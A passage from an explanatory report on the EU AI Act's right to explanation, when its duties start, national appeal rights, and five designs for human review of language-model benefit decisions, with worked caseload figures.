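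Article 86 is the most useful of the six to an individual. It entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, notes that the right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers many cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

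Article 86 less clearly requires the stated reasons to be the ones that produced the decision. If the warehouse worker's polished letter also said that a model had drafted it, it would appear to explain both the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it would still omit the old refusal that led to the result. The Court of Justice could require an explanation of the procedure actually used here too, as it did under the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but that judgment concerned a solely automated decision.

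### When the duties begin

The Annex III duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to December 2, 2027. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that providers could use to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

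Providers and public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply for systems that were on the market or in service before December 2, 2027, provided the design does not change significantly after the 2027 date. The draft guidelines, which are older than the amendment, still give August 2, 2026 as the cutoff for existing systems. According to the amendment's preamble, if one copy of a system meets the cutoff, later copies of the same type and model also get the 2030 deadline. For example, a vendor that installed a benefits tool in one city in November 2027 could sell the same tool to other cities in 2029, and none of them would have to meet the duties before August 2030.

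Agencies that use a language model may struggle to keep this extra time, because replacing the model inside a benefits tool could well be a significant design change, although the amendment doesn't define the term. Agencies would then have a reason to keep an old model for as long as possible. That would make past decisions easier to rerun on appeal, but it would also leave claimants subject to the older model's mistakes.

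Whether Article 86 already applies is disputable. The Act's general starting date is still August 2, 2026, and the amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading people have had a right to an explanation since then. A guide from Agent Liability EU gives the same date, but it predates the amendment. The law firm Steptoe notes more generally that the amendment does not change the dates of duties it does not address.

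The argument for a later date is that Article 86 applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in a postponed section. The right may therefore have nothing to apply to until December 2027. The provider's duty to give deployers the information they need to interpret the system's output is also postponed. The literal reading would also have the odd result that providers must already test their systems against requirements not yet in force, because the amendment did not postpone the rules on checking systems before sale.

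The later date is therefore probably the better reading, but a court could read the text differently. Even if the literal reading is right, the extra time for existing systems seems to apply to Article 86 too, so many people would not have the right to an explanation until 2030. An agency gains little by refusing an explanation because the right does not yet apply, since national law will often require it to give reasons anyway.

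### Where the right of appeal comes from

The right to appeal on the merits comes mainly from national law. In Germany, for example, someone whose claim for unemployment benefit is refused can file an objection with the agency and then go to a social court, which charges claimants no fee, investigates the facts itself and can order the agency to pay. The procedure is the same whether an official or a machine refused the claim.

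Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people procedural rights, including a hearing before an adverse decision, access to their file and reasons for the decision, but it binds only the EU's own institutions. National authorities have similar duties under the general principles of EU law, but only when they are applying EU law.

Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated the right to an effective remedy before an independent tribunal. Many benefits rest on national law alone, and it is unsettled whether the Charter applies to a decision about them just because the agency used a system that the AI Act regulates. At the least, Article 47 should let a person go to court if an agency withholds an explanation that it owes under Article 86 of the AI Act, though winning that case would get them only the explanation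 and not the benefit.

EU law gives people much stronger rights to challenge a decision where it governs the decision itself, as it does for asylum and short-stay visas. In *El Hassani* (2017), the Court of Justice held that someone refused a visa must be able to take the case to a court at some stage. In *Torubarov* (2019), Hungary's asylum office had refused a Russian applicant again after a court had twice overturned its refusals, and Hungarian law no longer let the court grant asylum itself. The Court of Justice held that Article 47 required the Hungarian court to substitute its own decision for the office's if it had already found that the applicant was entitled to protection and nothing relevant had changed. The same rule would apply if an office kept sending such a case back to the same language model.

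In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening airline passengers, the Court also connected Article 47 to opaque software. It observed that people might be unable to find out why an AI program had flagged them, which could deprive them of an effective remedy. An appeal court could apply the same reasoning to a refusal that an agency cannot explain, even before the AI Act's duties take effect.

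### Does the Act protect too little?

The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page introducing the law, says the law is needed partly because it is difficult to assess whether AI has unfairly disadvantaged someone, for instance in an application for a public benefit, and existing law is insufficient. Yet under the Act, that person must still rely on existing law to appeal. The 2021 proposal gave affected people no right to complain or to receive an explanation. The European Parliament added both rights in 2023, along with a right to challenge the regulator's decisions in court, but the final Act omits the right to a court challenge. Each member state can also decide how far to fine its own public bodies for breaking the rules.

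There are good reasons to leave appeal procedure to member states. Countries organize their social security and courts very differently, and a uniform European appeal for AI decisions would have to fit all of them. It would also give someone refused by a model different rights from someone refused by an official, and an agency could choose the appeal procedure by choosing whether to use a model. Some of the worst automated failures would be excluded. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, and the European Commission accepts that not every automated decision system is AI. Robodebt's averaging formula would therefore probably fall outside the Act, although the people it harmed needed a right of appeal regardless of the kind of software used.

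That is a good reason to leave appeals to national law, but it does not justify the Act's weak rules on evidence. A national tribunal can decide a claim afresh, but it may have no practical way to obtain the model's instructions or retrieved documents if the vendor's product never recorded them. EU-wide product rules are well suited to solving this problem because they can require vendors to build record-keeping into every system they sell. The Act would serve appeals much better if it required logs to preserve what the model received and produced in each case, required agencies to keep those logs until the time for appeal had passed, and allowed the person affected to see them.

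## Where to place the human: designs compared

A better log would preserve the evidence of what a model did, but somebody still has to look at it. National laws differ on when a person must do so. An agency that uses a language model has five main places to put that person:

1. An official signs off every case before the decision takes effect.
2. The model may grant a claim alone, but only an official may refuse one.
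3. The model decides alone, and a person looks again if the claimant asks (human review on request).
4. The model decides alone, and the agency sends selected refusals to a person without waiting for a request.
5. A second model carries out the first review, and a person decides only at the last stage.

### One caseload, five results

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a year and its model refuses 30,000 of them, 5,000 wrongly. An official takes ten minutes to check a draft decision and catches 40 percent of the wrongful refusals. A full review, in which someone reads the whole file and hears the claimant, takes an hour and corrects 80 percent of the wrongful refusals it covers. One in ten refused claimants asks for a review, and this rate is the same for rightful and wrongful refusals.

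Checking every refusal then corrects 2,000 of them. If review happens only on request, 3,000 people ask for it, of whom 500 were wrongly refused, and 400 of those refusals are corrected. The last two designs need more assumptions. Suppose a program selects 6,000 refusals for full review, including half of the wrongful ones. In the model-first design, suppose the second model handles the 3,000 requests and corrects half of the wrongful refusals among them, and 40 percent of the people it turns down go on to a human reviewer.

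| Design | Human reviews | Hours | Wrongful refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off on every case | 100,000 | 16,700 | 2,000 |
| Only a human may refuse | 30,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Human review on request | 3,000 | 3,000 | 400 |
| Automatic review of selected refusals | 6,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Model review first, human last | 1,100 | 1,100 | 330 |

Reviewing refusals on request takes fewer reviews per correction than checking every refusal, but more hours. Correcting one refusal takes 7.5 reviews on request, or 7.5 hours, compared with 15 checks, or 2.5 hours. Requests take less time per correction only if a full review takes less than twice as long as a check.

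Agencies can influence the appeal rate more easily than the other assumptions. If half of all refused people asked for a review instead of a tenth, the agency would correct 2,000 refusals, as many as by checking them all, but it would need 15,000 hours. The right to ask for a review is still worth having when officials check every refusal, because 3,000 wrongful refusals remain after the checks and requests at the original rate would correct another 240.

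The 40 percent is invented, like the other figures, and the Colorado trial did not measure anything like it. If hurried officials caught only 8 percent of the mistakes, 30,000 checks would correct 400 refusals, no more than the requests do.

### Human sign-off on every case

Austria has generally required a person to approve every written decision, even when a computer produces them in bulk. The lower house of its parliament passed a bill on September 23, 2026 that changes this. *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that once the law is officially published, authorities will be able to use fixed rules or AI to issue written decisions without human approval. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a person to make the final decision only where an impact assessment puts the system in the top two of four levels, which cover serious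 effects that are hard to reverse.

Having a human sign every case makes most sense when a grant can hurt someone as much as a refusal can. For example, a building permit affects the neighbor, and an arbitration award to one company is a loss for the other. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) reports that German legal scholars rule out full automation where third parties must take part in the procedure. For ordinary benefit claims, reviewers would find only wrong grants in the extra 11,700 hours in the example.

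Sign-off can also leave the claimant with fewer rights. Finland's patent and registration office (PRH) says that the Finnish rules on automated decisions, which require an authority to disclose how it automates them, do not apply when its computer system drafts a decision and an officer handles the case. An agency could therefore avoid the rules by having an officer spend a few seconds signing each draft. Britain's test of meaningful human involvement closes this gap in principle, but someone has to prove how the officer worked.

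Finnish law also allows a more promising order of work. Varma, a pension insurer, explains on its page *Automated decision-making* that a program may decide a case once a person has assessed the parts that need individual consideration. In the warehouse worker's case, an official would read the file and decide whether the remark about living on 12 hours was a request for the old hours back. The program would then apply the remaining rules and produce the letter. The official would make the judgment before there was a draft that could anchor it.

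### Only a human may refuse

Several American states have chosen this design for health insurance. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or another qualified health professional to make any decision that denies, delays or changes care for reasons of medical necessity. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 also requires the reviewing doctor to use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Medicare's WISeR pilot uses the same design.

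The main attraction of this design is that refusals take staff time and grants do not, which gives the agency a small reason to pay in doubtful cases. The way WISeR pays its vendors partly cancels this advantage. Automatic grants can also reach people who would never apply. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) describes how the Austrian reform lets authorities provide some benefits without an application, modeled on a family allowance that already works this way.

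However, like the hiring manager in the British regulator's case study, an official who sees only proposed refusals knows the model's answer before opening the file. An agency could mix some proposed grants into the queue and hide the model's answer until the official has recorded a view. Adding 3,000 grants to the 30,000 refusals would increase the work by a tenth.

The other weakness is wrong grants, which are the risk with Wisconsin's payment model. The agency may later demand the money back, leaving the claimant in debt. An agency that lets a model grant claims should therefore bear the cost of the model's mistakes, unless the claimant misled the agency.

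### Human review on request

Recent laws favor letting people seek human review after an automated decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organizations make most significant decisions solely by automated means if they inform the person and allow that person to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, so they would cover many disability claims. In the United States, White House memorandum M-25-21 directed federal agencies in April 2025 to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, to people harmed by decisions that rely on high-impact AI. The memorandum does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance.

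Finland and Germany allow full automation only for a limited range of cases. Finland's rules, which date from May 2023, allow it when a matter needs no case-specific consideration or when a person has already done that part. The bill behind them covered only rule-based automation, according to slides by the legal researcher Hirvonen (2023). The transport agency Traficom sends any case that needs individual assessment to an official and uses no learning AI in its automated decisions. Under this approach, a language model could draft for a Finnish official but could not decide alone.

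Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which rules out full automation where officials have discretion, has few uses so far. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer mention notices for the broadcasting fee and vehicle registration. Social benefits fall under a separate clause in the social code, which permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. That wording leaves more room for a language model, because there may be fewer reasons to involve an official as the technology improves. An authority must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that its automated procedure would not pick up. A rule-based program cannot read a paragraph about a quarrel at work, so staff must handle the case, whereas a language model can at least read it.

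Austria goes furthest. Parlament Österreich's *539 der Beilagen XXVIII. GP*, the explanatory notes to the bill, describes a special objection that removes the automated decision and guarantees a new one by an official, so the claimant does not have to prove a mistake in the automated one. The notes also rely on a 1987 Constitutional Court ruling on the question that divided the judges in Pintarich. The court held that an official decision need not come from any particular person's mental process, as long as the authority really controls how the computer produces it. An Austrian claimant therefore always has a decision to object to.

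Control is easy to show for a rule program, because the head of the authority approves the program and therefore every result it can produce. Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, the notes to an earlier draft of the reform, acknowledges that control is harder to show for systems based on machine learning. epicenter.works' *Offener Brief AVG*, an open letter from a digital-rights group, accepts full automation for low-risk mass cases with clear rules, but objects that the reform does not take enough account of how differently language models work from rule programs.

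The objection is a good one. The earlier notes argue that an authority can automate even discretionary decisions if it sets out in advance how to use the discretion. In a rule program, those instructions determine the result. A language model will probably follow its instructions but may not, so an authority that wants to claim control should have to show, on test files, how often the model does what the instructions require.

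### Automatic review of selected refusals

German tax law uses a version of this design. Staff handle a return if a risk-management system flags it, a random check picks it, or the taxpayer asks for their attention in a special field of the form. A program assesses the rest. The criteria for flagging are confidential because taxpayers who knew them could arrange their returns to avoid a check.

A benefits agency would need different flags, because it would be looking for people it had wronged rather than people who might have cheated. It could select refusals for review where repeated runs disagree, where a second model reaches a different result, or where the claimant wrote an explanation that the refusal letter doesn't mention. It has little reason to keep these criteria secret, because a claimant could at worst use them to obtain a review.

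The design's results depend on how well the flags identify wrongful refusals. If the flags were no better than chance, the 6,000 selected refusals would include only 1,000 wrongful ones, and reviewers would correct 800 instead of 2,000. Flags also tend to miss the same kinds of mistake every year, so part of the sample should always be random. People whose refusals are not selected still need a way to request a review.

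### Model review first, a human last

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) will allow a version of this design for bodies that settle disputes between consumers and traders out of court. If such a body uses automated means in its decision-making, it must tell both sides in advance. Either side may then ask for a person from the body to review the outcome, and the body must inform them of that right. The reviewer must meet the directive's standards of expertise, independence and impartiality. Member states must adopt the rules by March 20, 2028 and apply them from September 20 of that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 amending Directive 2013/11/EU on alternative dispute resolution*.

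The right covers any software that influences whether the body accepts a dispute or what it decides, except software used for purely administrative or technical tasks, so it is wider than the GDPR's right against solely automated decisions. A consumer with a complaint about a faulty product will have a clearer right to a human than many people denied unemployment benefits by an agency.

Giving both sides the same right to request human review may still favor traders, who have staff to use it. Suppose software decides 1,000 disputes and makes 50 mistakes against consumers and 50 against traders. Traders request a review after every loss, consumers request one after a tenth of theirs, and reviewers correct 80 percent of the mistakes they see. After review, 46 mistakes against consumers remain, but only 10 against traders. A body can avoid this imbalance by also sending a random share of consumers'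 losses to a reviewer.

In public administration, the law is more cautious about machines that review other decisions. The Austrian bill excludes certain decisions in appeal proceedings from full automation, and the EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule for complaints to platforms. This caution makes sense where people tire of appealing. In the example, 1,650 of the 2,750 people whom the second model turned down gave up before reaching a person, including 150 who had been wrongly refused. The design would work much better if the second model reviewed all 30,000 refusals before any letter went out. If it again found half of the mistakes, it would correct 2,500 at almost no cost. A person should still review the case of anyone who then objects, because the remaining mistakes are largely ones that both models make.

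### What decides whether people use a right

People need to know that a model decided and that they can ask for a person. In Finland, the party learns that a program resolved the matter and how to seek review of a negative decision, according to *Automated decision-making* by the country's legal register center (Oikeusrekisterikeskus). Austria's bill requires authorities to list online the kinds of matter they automate. Such a list is useful to advisers and journalists, but few people check it before opening a letter, so the letter itself should carry the notice.

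Notice also has to reach the recipient, and Michigan's fraud notices often did not. German law avoids this problem when an authority makes a decision available for download. The recipient must have consented to electronic delivery and can withdraw consent at any time. If nobody downloads the decision within ten days, it does not count as delivered.

The timing of the choice matters too. The earlier Austrian draft let people reject automation at the start of a case and also object at the end, but the later bill's list of safeguards omits the early choice. Januschewsky (2026), in *KI-Bescheide in Österreich*, complains that the reform replaces a human in the loop with a "Human on Request". An early choice has limits, because most claimants cannot yet know whether they will need it, and anyone who expects a simple grant will choose the faster automated route. It is most useful to people with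 unusual cases, who can see in advance that a form will not cover their circumstances.

An agency can file the appeal itself so that the person does not have to, as already happens at the second stage in Medicare Advantage. Doing this for every refusal in the example would correct 4,000 mistakes but take 30,000 hours. Filing automatically only for people who are in hospital, have no fixed address or do not read the language of the letter would take far fewer hours and reach those least able to appeal themselves.

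Suttle and Lillis's experiment suggests that other claimants need help with their argument more than with the form. Bavaria requires authorities that fully automate a procedure to offer advice, information and hearings by non-digital means, with easy-to-find contact details. Austria's bill lets authorities advise people through a chatbot, but the chatbot must first show them other ways to reach the authority. The system must also store the whole conversation and let the person access it. A claimant who missed a benefit because of bad advice could then prove what advice the chatbot gave, which is rarely possible after a telephone call.

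Deadlines for challenging a decision are often short. Nevada allows 11 days, and Januschewsky reports two weeks for the Austrian objection, although the authority has two months to cancel or change the decision on its own initiative. A short deadline protects people who rely on the result, such as a builder with a permit. Nobody relies on the refusal of a benefit like this, so the claimant could have at least as long to challenge it as the authority has to change it.

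Even a small fee can deter people with good cases. In the example, only 13 percent of those who ask for review win, since most refusals are correct. Someone who knows only that figure and has a €100 claim would expect to gain about €13 by asking, which is less than a €20 fee. A wrongly refused person has an 80 percent chance of winning but cannot know it. Even if winners get the fee back, its expected cost is about €17, still more than the expected gain. Under the consumer directive, procedures should preferably be free, any fee should be nominal, and refunds are encouraged when the complaint is justified. Review of a model's decision on a basic benefit should be free.

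Whether a person can afford to wait for an appeal depends on whether they are paid during it. The Austrian objection helps someone who has been ordered to repay money, because the order lapses until an official decides again, but a new applicant just goes back to waiting for a decision. If the agency in the example paid all 3,000 people $300 a week for the eight weeks that a review takes, it would spend $7.2 million, including $6.24 million on the 2,600 who lose. More people would also appeal, some of them only for the payments. If reviews took two weeks, the payments to those who lose would fall to $1.56 million, so the agency would have a strong reason to decide quickly. It could also limit the payments to people without savings and recover them only from those who had lied.

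### Matching the design to the decision

Four features of a decision matter most: how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the harm, how much judgment the rule leaves, and whether the people affected can appeal.

| Decision | Suitable design | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle registration or a broadcasting fee | Human review on request | Fixed rules, small sums and mistakes that are easy to undo |
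| Child benefit based on official records | Only a human may refuse | A quick grant helps, and some eligible people never apply |
| Unemployment pay after a disputed resignation | Only a human may refuse, after forming a view without the draft | The rule needs judgment about what people said and meant |
| Long-term care for people who are ill or confused | Only a human may refuse, with automatic full review of selected refusals | Many could not manage an appeal |
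| Deportation, eviction or urgent treatment | Human sign-off, with a hearing before any harmful decision takes effect | A later correction may be useless |
| A building permit that a neighbor opposes | Human sign-off on every case | Either result harms someone |
| Small consumer complaints | Model review first, human last | There are many cases, and waiting costs more than most mistakes |

Reversibility should come first when these features conflict. Stopping a payment may follow a fixed rule and involve a small weekly sum, but the recipient may lose their home before anyone looks at the objection. That case should be handled like the evictions, unless the agency keeps paying until a human reviewer has decided. Interim payment can change which design is acceptable because it replaces an irreversible loss with a sum of money that the agency can settle afterwards.

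A claimant's ability to appeal is the hardest feature to judge from the type of decision. Some people who receive the broadcasting fee notice have dementia or have just gone into hospital, and may be unable to ask for a review, even though the fee seems well suited to review on request. If the agency's records show that people in one district or age group almost never ask for review, while random checks find as many mistakes in their cases as in others, the agency should select their cases for review itself.
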